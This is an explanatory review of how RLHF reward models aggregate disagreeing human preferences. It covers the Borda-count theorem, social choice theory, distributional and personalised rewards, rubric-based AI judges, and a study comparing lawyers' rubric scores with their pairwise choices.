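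A single evaluator's preferences can also form a circle. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) describes someone who prefers sentence 1 to sentence 2, and 2 to 3, because of their grammar, but prefers 3 to 1 because it is more fluent. Amidei doesn't count this as plain inconsistency, because the evaluator has changed criteria. He warns that looking for circles is a poor test of consistency when the criterion is as broad as overall quality, which is what preference labels usually record. The absence of circles is also weak evidence of consistency, since someone who tosses a coin for each of three pairs avoids a circle 75% of the time.

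When an evaluator's choices contain no cycles, a simple way to score each response is to count how many others it beats. Fitting one reward model to many evaluators' choices has a similar effect.

### Why the fitted reward follows a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. It includes who the evaluator was, what mood she was in and which criterion she applied. They prove that fitting one reward to pooled labels combines these hidden differences according to the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A response's Borda score is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

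Borda(A) = average of P(A chosen over X) across every other response X

The proof has three steps.

1. Training adjusts the rewards until no small change lowers the loss. At that point, the wins that the model predicts for each response, added up over its rivals, equal its actual wins:

   sum of σ(r(A) − r(X)) = sum of P(A chosen over X)

2. Predicted wins rise with reward, because σ is an increasing function. Of any two responses, the one with the higher reward has more predicted wins.
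3. Since predicted and actual totals match, that response also has more actual wins, and so a higher Borda score.

The proof assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited labels, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. It also uses a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee that a solution exists. Real reward models have few labels per prompt and must generalise from similar text, so they follow the rule only approximately. The theorem covers only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them.

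An example from the paper shows how odd the order can be. Response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest. C is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. A majority prefers A to B and A to C, yet the Borda scores are 60% for A, 65% for B and 25% for C, so B gets the highest reward. Solving the equation in step 1 gives these predictions:

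| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 60% | 46% |
| A chosen over C | 60% | 74% |
| B chosen over C | 90% | 76% |

B comes first because it beats C reliably. The Borda count uses each person's ranking but ignores the strength of their preferences, so preferring A to B by seven units counts no more than preferring B to C by one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives too little weight to the low-income students, who care a great deal about the grant. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so ignoring intensity sometimes protects against that danger.

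The Borda count of pooled judgments normally ranks responses by average value if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Ordinary slips of judgment may come close to meeting these conditions. The Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average value when some responses divide people more than others do.

### Dependence on the alternatives

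*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO has the same property, and that the result depends on which responses the developer samples, even with unlimited data. In the example above, C makes up a third of the responses and B comes first. If C made up less than a quarter, A would come first, even with everyone's preferences unchanged. Developers usually choose which responses to compare for practical reasons, and may not realise that the choice can affect whose preferences prevail.

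Shirali and colleagues also argue that DPO promotes mediocrity. Suppose a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to users who love long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to users who love short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to users who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

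DPO ranks medium summaries first, but only narrowly. If individual choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, medium beats each other length just 50.3% of the time. Medium is also not clearly the wrong answer, since it is the only length that gives every group something.

A developer who likes that compromise might want to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues reject this because labels don't show which group is worst off. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves its choices unchanged but can turn it from the worst-off group into the best-off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem, and they recommend the plain average over people. The problem comes from relying on labels alone, so a developer with other evidence about who is badly served could still give priority to that group.

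To show that such reversals also occur in real data, the researchers used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although each political group ranked it only second or third, and changing the mix of alternatives changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question, and survey options aren't chatbot responses, so the example doesn't show how often reversals happen in RLHF. They report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

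### Where voting theory fits badly

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward modelling as a form of preference aggregation whenever evaluators really disagree. Social choice theorists have long studied how groups can combine their members' preferences. Their most famous result, Arrow's theorem, is that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One of these conditions, which the Borda count violates, is that the group's ranking of A and B shouldn't depend on how people rank C.

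Arrow's theorem doesn't directly show that RLHF can't combine preferences fairly, because it concerns rankings of separate options, while RLHF fits continuous rewards to probabilities. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that Arrow's conditions don't carry over directly, even though it argues against pooling.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe other differences between elections and RLHF. An election usually has a fixed list of candidates and a fixed set of voters, who often rank every candidate, and it produces a winner. In RLHF, the possible prompts and responses are endless, each evaluator sees only a few pairs, and the evaluators may not represent the users. The reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared.

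Some requirements from voting theory also apply to reward learning. For example, if everyone prefers A to B, A should get the higher reward. Others have no clear equivalent, such as the requirement that an option ranked first by a majority must win. It is also unclear how far concerns about strategic voting carry over. In the three-response case, evaluators who want A to win could help it by choosing C over B, even though they prefer B. A would overtake B if slightly more than a tenth of evaluators did this. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat such incentives as a vulnerability, while Dai and Fleisig think they matter less when the number of alternatives is very large. An evaluator who sees only a few pairs probably can't tell which false answer would help her.

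Developers can also use other voting rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that developers can compute several of them from only the share of people who prefer each response in each pair. The Copeland rule, for example, counts how many rivals a response beats by majority, and it would put A first in the same example. The Borda count therefore comes from the standard loss, and developers can avoid it while still using pairwise labels.

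*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that a fair reward model doesn't guarantee a fair language model. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer response A to response B, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. With a KL penalty of τ = 1, the best model under the training objective writes A 60% of the time when it writes one of the two. With τ = 0.1, that rises to 98%. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the weaker penalty nearly eliminates the response the minority prefers.

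### Do reward models register disagreement?

When annotators are split over two responses, a reward model that gives each response a single score can at least reflect the split by scoring them similarly. Zhang and colleagues, who traced many disagreements to style and unclear requests, tested whether reward models learn to do this. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the combined verdict on each pair or every individual label, and tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset.

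The reward models scored contested pairs of responses almost as decisively as agreed ones. One model was trained on the combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when no evaluator rejected the majority's choice, 1.34 when evaluators had strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 when most evaluators called a tie. The model therefore scored pairs that divided evaluators more like pairs with an agreed winner than like ties.

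Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model could detect contested pairs, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When they used a small reward gap as the sign of a contested pair, the standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, and training on every individual label didn't help.

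Their alternative is a distributional reward, which gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In one version, the model predicts a mean and a spread. A difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference. If the difference averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of evaluators will call a tie. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and about 23% will strongly prefer each response. With single-number rewards, the difference would be zero in both cases, so it wouldn't show whether evaluators were indifferent or divided.

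The best distributional models reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, an improvement of about 0.16 on each dataset. An AUROC of 0.615 means the detector still gets the order wrong nearly four times in ten. The mean-and-spread version predicted individual choices about as accurately as the standard models.

Even a weak detector can help a developer find cases worth checking by hand. Zhang and colleagues used one to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time, so a model that consistently refused such requests would have lost points.

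### Distributional, group-aware and personalised rewards

A developer who uses a distributional reward has to decide what to do when the spread is wide. Siththaranjan and colleagues took a cautious approach, comparing responses by the rewards near the bottom of each range. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without indicating which of the two each label reflected, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25% of the prompts. One of the distributional models did so on 32% when the researchers compared average rewards, but on only 13% with the cautious approach. That model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

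The improvement therefore came from the rule for using the spread. That rule suits responses that some evaluators consider dangerous, but it could also penalise a joke or a political argument that many people like and a few hate. The test was partly artificial, because the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data to mix the two standards thoroughly. They also didn't train a chatbot on the rewards.

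Group-aware methods keep separate rewards for different groups. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one group better off without making another worse off. This rules out wasteful answers but often doesn't settle which group to favor. In the example with gains of 1 and 10, both A and B are Pareto-optimal. Somebody also has to define the groups, and people who share a nationality or an income level may disagree about tone.

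Another approach is to make the range of a model's answers match the range of views in a population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) does this with data on people's actual values. It describes an earlier method by Feng and colleagues that combines models of different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, and weights each model by its community's share of the population. A developer with users in a hundred countries has to decide which population to match.

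Personalised methods avoid some of these choices by giving different users different rewards. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable representing a user's preferences and use it as an extra input to the reward model. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that pooling is especially bad for people who are in the minority on several things at once. Suppose 60% of users hold the majority preference on each of three unrelated matters, such as formality, detail and directness. Only 22% of users (0.6³) are then in the majority on all three, so most get a model that misses at least one of their preferences.

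A developer still has to decide which preferences a personalised model should follow. The model should probably give short answers to a user who likes them, but it probably shouldn't tell a user that her false beliefs are true because she likes to hear it. The developer also needs a default for new users, whose preferences are unknown.

Most of these methods need more than anonymous labels. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each label with another from the same person allows a partial correction to DPO. With feedback from every type of user on every pair, they can design a loss that yields the policy with the best average reward, but this loss uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the remaining pairs. Using all the data would require training separate reward models, which costs more.

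In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose recording how long each choice takes. They assume that an evaluator gathers evidence for each option until she has enough to decide, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. Under this model, they prove that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even if each anonymous evaluator makes only one choice. However, people may also answer quickly because they skim, or slowly because a response is long. Preference strength in this model also describes how someone decides, so it doesn't settle whether one person's benefit can be compared with another's.

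### How pooling choices change the trained model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people to test the effects of changing who gave the feedback, the rating scale, how conflicting ratings were combined, and the training method. According to *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), all four can change how the trained model behaves. Two developers could therefore start with the same people and end up with different models because one took a majority vote and the other kept the disagreement.

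Chua and colleagues studied an earlier step, the choice of a single winner. They showed 20 Malaysian participants three responses to each prompt and asked whether each was acceptable. Their motivating example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them. On those prompts, a developer who kept only the most accepted response would discard at least one other that a majority found acceptable.

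That figure is less striking than it looks because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support. The result shows that participants often found more than one response acceptable. It doesn't show that cultural differences were the reason, although participants' written explanations suggest this in some cases. The researchers also didn't train a reward model. A reward model can give two good answers equally high scores, so a single reward doesn't have to discard either.

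Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Binary* that binary choices miss users' broader preferences when a prompt has several correct answers. For example, if evaluators consider both 1957 and 1963 acceptable answers but must pick one, a 60/40 split in favor of 1957 could make 1963 look like a worse answer.

### The case for one reward

Shirali and colleagues accept that one policy for everyone is necessary when the developer can't observe what type of user is asking. They add that such a policy may also be preferable when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, a chatbot shouldn't change the drug dose it gives because a user prefers bold answers.

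Many comparisons also aren't seriously contested. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, 61% of MultiPref's pairs and 76% of HelpSteer2's were uncontested, including ties and pairs on which evaluators differed only slightly. When nearly everyone prefers the same response, the Borda count, the majority and the average will usually agree, so a more elaborate reward would add complexity for little benefit.

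A single reward function can also favor different answers for different users, because the reward depends on the prompt. A model can learn to be brief with users who ask for brevity. If a student mentions her family's income, the reward model can use what would otherwise be hidden context. If the prompt doesn't state her family's income, the chatbot can ask about it, or it can mention the Pell Grant in one sentence that richer students can skip.

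This is a good argument for having a default, but it doesn't justify the one that comes from fitting pooled labels. A developer could choose the answer most people prefer, the one with the highest estimated average benefit, or one that no group strongly dislikes, and could explain that choice to users. Standard training instead tends to rank responses by Borda count, so the winner can depend on which other responses the developer happened to sample.

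## Stating the criteria: separate ratings, rubrics and explanations

Besides asking evaluators to choose between two responses, developers can ask them to mark incorrect sentences, rate accuracy and tone separately, explain their reasons, or check each response against a list of criteria. These tasks take longer than picking a winner, so they have to improve the training signal enough to justify the extra time.

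### Marking errors and rating qualities

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had evaluators highlight irrelevant or repetitive passages and false or unsupported statements in long answers, and note what was missing. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. The one for facts scored every sentence, so a false sentence could lower the reward at that point without affecting the reward for the rest of the answer. The resulting language model did better than one trained on overall preferences. But the researchers still had to choose how much weight to give each reward, and giving more to relevance made the answers shorter.

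Span marking locates an error only when the evaluator notices it. An unmarked sentence may be correct, or the evaluator may not have checked it. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers who were looking for factual errors reported far fewer than the researchers did.

Rating several qualities of the whole response takes less work. HelpSteer2's evaluators gave separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With separate scores, a developer can later change how much each quality counts without collecting new labels. Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, while B scores 3 and 4. A wins by 12 to 10 if helpfulness counts double, but B wins by 11 to 9 if correctness does.

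Reweighting works only if the scores measure different things, but Hosking and colleagues found that a bad general impression can lower several scores at once.

### Written reasons

Evaluators can also explain their choices in words. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset keeps individual evaluators' preferences with short written reasons. In the example about the number of days from 1 March to 1 May, an evaluator who preferred the wrong answer of 60 might write "A shows its working". The developer would then know that she rewarded the presentation and probably hadn't checked the sum.

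An evaluator's written explanation is evidence of why she preferred a response, but she may have chosen first and found a reason afterwards. The developer can test the explanation by changing the feature she cited and asking her to compare the responses again. If she said she preferred response A because it included the working, but still prefers it without the working, that wasn't the whole reason. Preference datasets rarely include such tests.

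Written explanations are also hard to use in training. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the annotator's choice between two responses, so a developer who trains an ordinary reward model discards the text. Developers can instead use the explanations to train a model that criticises responses, or read them to decide which criteria to put in a rubric.

### One response pair, from criteria to reward

Many developers now write the criteria first and have a language model apply them. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. It starts with a "meta-rubric", a general text about what good responses do and how to write criteria for a particular case. A language model with no special training as a judge then takes these steps.

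1. It lists the red lines for the request, such as safety risks, explicit instructions and facts that a response must not get wrong.
2. It picks out between one and five decisive differences between the two responses and labels each one "veto", "core", "important" or "highlight".
3. It turns these differences into criteria with weights, using the meta-rubric as a guide.
4. It compares the responses on each criterion and gives a verdict from −2 (the first is much worse) to 2 (the first is much better).

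A separate calculation then combines the verdicts:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

Take an invented case. A user has twisted an ankle and wants advice in under 100 words. Answer A briskly says to rest the ankle, ice it and keep it raised. Answer B gives the same advice more cautiously and adds that anyone who can't put weight on the foot should get an X-ray. The judge might produce this:

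| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on A against B | Weight × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to get medical help | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| Gets to the point | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sounds reassuring | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is −1, and dividing by 6 gives a score of −0.17, so B wins narrowly. If medical help had a weight of 2 instead of 3, the score would be (−4 + 4 + 1) / 5 = 0.2, and A would win, even though the judge's observations about both answers would be the same.

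Some faults are too serious for other strengths to offset. If A had told the user to go for a run, the judge would treat this as a veto and give a verdict of −100, however brief A was. The judge also repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, and the system records "same" if the two results contradict each other.

During reinforcement learning, the language model writes a group of responses to each prompt. The system picks one at random as a reference and compares the others with it. It then adds the results of any checks that a program can make:

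reward = score against the reference + γ × sum of check results

Each check gives 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and γ sets how much the checks count. If B is the reference, A is within the word limit and γ is 0.5, A's reward is −0.17 + 0.5 = 0.33. The training algorithm uses only this number, adjusted for the other rewards in the group. The developer can keep the table and see which criterion made A lose the comparison, but training can convey this to the language model only through many rewards, as in ordinary RLHF.

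### How much rubric rewards improve on a scalar reward model

On four benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the right response, the best version of Jia and colleagues' rubric system averaged 89.4%, against 84.3% for the best open reward model they tested. That comparison favours the rubric system, because its judge had 235 billion parameters and the reward model had 8 billion. They also report a fairer comparison, in which both methods used Qwen3-8B.

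| Benchmark | Trained reward model | Open Rubric System |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 82.6% | 92.4% |
| JudgeBench | 73.4% | 89.5% |
| RewardBench v2 | 78.2% | 75.1% |
| PPE Preference, Chinese part | 76.4% | 73.5% |

The rubric system still had the higher average, but it lost on two of the four benchmarks. One of those was PPE Preference, which consists of votes by real chatbot users and is the closest of the four to ordinary preference data. The gains were on benchmarks that mostly test correctness, where a model that reasons through a list has an obvious advantage over one that outputs a score immediately. These gains may come as much from the reasoning as from the criteria.

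Jia and colleagues also used the large judge to train a language model, and compared it with one trained on a scalar reward model. The average score over five public tests rose from 68.4 to 71.3. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding, fell by a point. The experiment used a single starting model, so the evidence that the judge improves training is encouraging but thin. The method also takes a lot of compute. Scoring responses took 45% of the time in each training step and used 128 GPUs.

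The system also depended on human comparisons, which helped determine the judge's criteria. To improve the meta-rubric, an automated search added, deleted and changed criteria, and kept the versions that best matched people's choices on about 2,000 labelled pairs. Accuracy on PPE Preference was 74.6% with the original expert-written version and 82.3% after the search and some further editing for that kind of data.

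Two other results suggest that criteria work better when the judge can compare the responses. Accuracy on PPE Preference fell from 82.3% to 76.2% when the judge scored each response separately, and to 75.5% when it wrote the criteria from the user's question alone. Criteria written before seeing the responses evidently missed some of what mattered. But a judge that sees both responses first may form a preference and then write criteria to support it, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

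### Recovering criteria from existing labels

Researchers have also tried to infer the criteria from labels that people have already given. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues had a language model suggest principles that could explain the choices in labelled pairs, such as "prefer the response that admits uncertainty". They merged similar suggestions, tested how well each one reproduced the labels, and kept a short list.

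This can show that the list predicts people's choices, but not that people were following it. A rule about length, for example, may reproduce most of the labels given by someone who cares only about accuracy.

*What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva, Milli and colleagues in 2025, relies less on a language model's guesses. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each input with a handful of active features out of a large set. Each input is the difference between the numerical representations of the two responses in a pair. A language model then names each feature, and the researchers estimate how well the feature predicts which response wins. They found that Reddit users tended to prefer jokes and informality, while the people who labelled Anthropic's data and PRISM tended to reject them. The method is good for finding unexpected patterns because nobody has to list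 the features beforehand. But each name is still a guess about what the feature detects, and a feature called "informal" might partly track short sentences.

Lv and colleagues use experts' preferences between research reports to train a model that writes a new rubric for each question. A judge model scores both reports in a pair on each rubric item, and the rubric-writing model receives a reward of 1 if the report that experts preferred has the higher weighted average and −1 if it doesn't. Smaller adjustments to the reward depend on the rubric's format and on an AI judge's assessment of its quality. This approach is attractive because experts compare reports once and never have to write rubrics for new questions. But the model receives the same reward whether the rubric's criteria match the experts' real reasons or only correlate with them.

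Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, asked which human values appear in preference data. They drew up seven categories from the philosophical literature, and five researchers assigned one to each of 6,501 texts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The most common were "information seeking" (37.0%) and "wisdom and knowledge" (30.8%), while "well-being and peace" accounted for 5.9% and "justice, human and animal rights" for 3.1%. The researchers then trained a classifier to label the whole dataset. People who checked 500 of its labels judged 84% to be correct.

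These figures describe what the conversations contain, not what evaluators preferred. If a user asks how to poach an egg, the text will probably count as information seeking whichever reply the evaluator chose. The audit covered both the chosen and the rejected texts, but the classifier was poorly suited to comparing them to find which values helped a reply win. Its input was limited to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the two texts in each of Anthropic's pairs are identical up to the final reply. If the classifier kept only the beginning of each text, as such models usually do, its input would often have been the same for both.

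A stronger test of why people prefer one response to another would change one feature of a response and show the pair again. A recent study of lawyers includes such a test, and the result considerably changes how to interpret the study's main finding.

### Lawyers with and without rubrics

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics directly with pairwise choices. They recruited 51 American lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience and gave them 30 tasks from a collection built by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included summarising a credit agreement and drafting questions for a client interview. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with points for content, structure and style and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

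To compare the two methods, the researchers needed to know which responses were better without using either one, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses that were meant to differ in quality. Its instructions set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate", and it wrote 50 versions of each task's response at each level. For each task, a lawyer saw one response from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The method alternated from task to task, which produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

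| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level won, individual judgments | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the pooled judgments put the three levels in the intended order, and random orders would average 0. The lawyers' comparisons reached 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubric, even though an individual lawyer picked the intended winner only two-thirds of the time. Pooling makes up for many of the individual errors. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels, and if each is right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling more rubric scores doesn't help nearly as much, because the rubric barely separates the levels.

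The time saving is real, since three responses need three judgments under either method. Comparisons also beat rubric scores with all eight AI judges tested.

The weak point is how the researchers defined quality. They checked their levels by having one very experienced lawyer review the approach and by having GPT-5.4 choose between responses from different levels. It chose "excellent" over "good" 69% of the time, and "good" over "intermediate" 67% of the time. But telling a model to be more thorough also makes it write more. The higher-level response was longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so always picking the longer response would have reproduced the intended order almost perfectly.

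To test this, 12 of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of their earlier pairs. The "excellent" response stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the other one to be longer than it. The share of comparisons won by the "excellent" response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50% + Q + L

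after = 50% + Q − L

L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. With equal lengths, the "excellent" response would win about 57% of the time. This is slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the follow-up covered a different mix of pairs and didn't repeat the rubric scoring.

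The lawyers weren't necessarily biased, because a longer legal memo can cover more exceptions, and Claude may have added useful analysis when it lengthened the weaker response. The equations can't be used to distinguish padding from substance, but they do show that the main result doesn't prove that lawyers recognised subtle qualities the rubrics missed.

The results by experience are another reason for caution. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the intended winner 74% of the time, while those with at least 20 years did so 56% of the time. The senior group had only seven lawyers, but if the levels matched what good lawyers value, you wouldn't expect the most senior lawyers' choices to be the closest to chance.

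The rubrics had problems too. Two responses from different levels got the same points on a single criterion about three-quarters of the time. Many criteria seem to have asked for something that the weaker responses also included. Better rubrics might have done better, and other kinds of quality might have given a different result, since the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together. The study also didn't train a model on either kind of judgment, so it can't show which makes the better reward.

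### What a rubric gains and loses

A rubric's clearest advantage is that people can find out what went wrong with it. When GPT-5.4 applied the lawyers' rubrics, "excellent" responses earned more positive points than "intermediate" ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also lost more in deductions (3.0 against 1.9), so they finished slightly behind. Once the researchers removed the deductions, "excellent" responses had higher average scores than "intermediate" ones in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. With only a preference label, nobody could have separated the positive points from the deductions or rescored the same judgments without the deductions.

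Evidence that rubrics make judgments more repeatable is mixed. Researchers sorting Anthropic's conversations by value reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 on a shared set of 200, far above the usual figures for preferences. But they had discussed the categories at length first, and assigning a topic-like label is easier than judging quality. When different lawyers scored the same response with the same rubric, their agreement was only 0.442, about the level experts reached when choosing between research reports. Only three comparisons in the lawyers' study were judged by more than one lawyer, so it can't show which method is more repeatable. AI judges can apply a rubric more consistently than people, but their rubric scores, like their overall choices, can be consistently wrong.

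A rubric also gives no credit for anything it doesn't mention. This is a serious problem when grading a limerick, but a minor one when checking a word limit or a drug dose. Training makes the problem worse, because the language model is rewarded only for meeting the listed criteria. Adding a criterion for overall quality would cover what the rubric leaves out, but it would also bring back the vague question the rubric was meant to replace.

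A rubric also doesn't settle disagreements about values. In the ankle example, people who like brisk advice would presumably give medical help a weight of 2, and people who like cautious advice would give it a 3. They could agree on every verdict in the table and still want different responses to win. The developer has to pick a weight, whereas a developer who trains on pooled labels has to accept whatever balance the evaluators and the loss produce. If the developer publishes the weight, users and critics can see it and argue about it.
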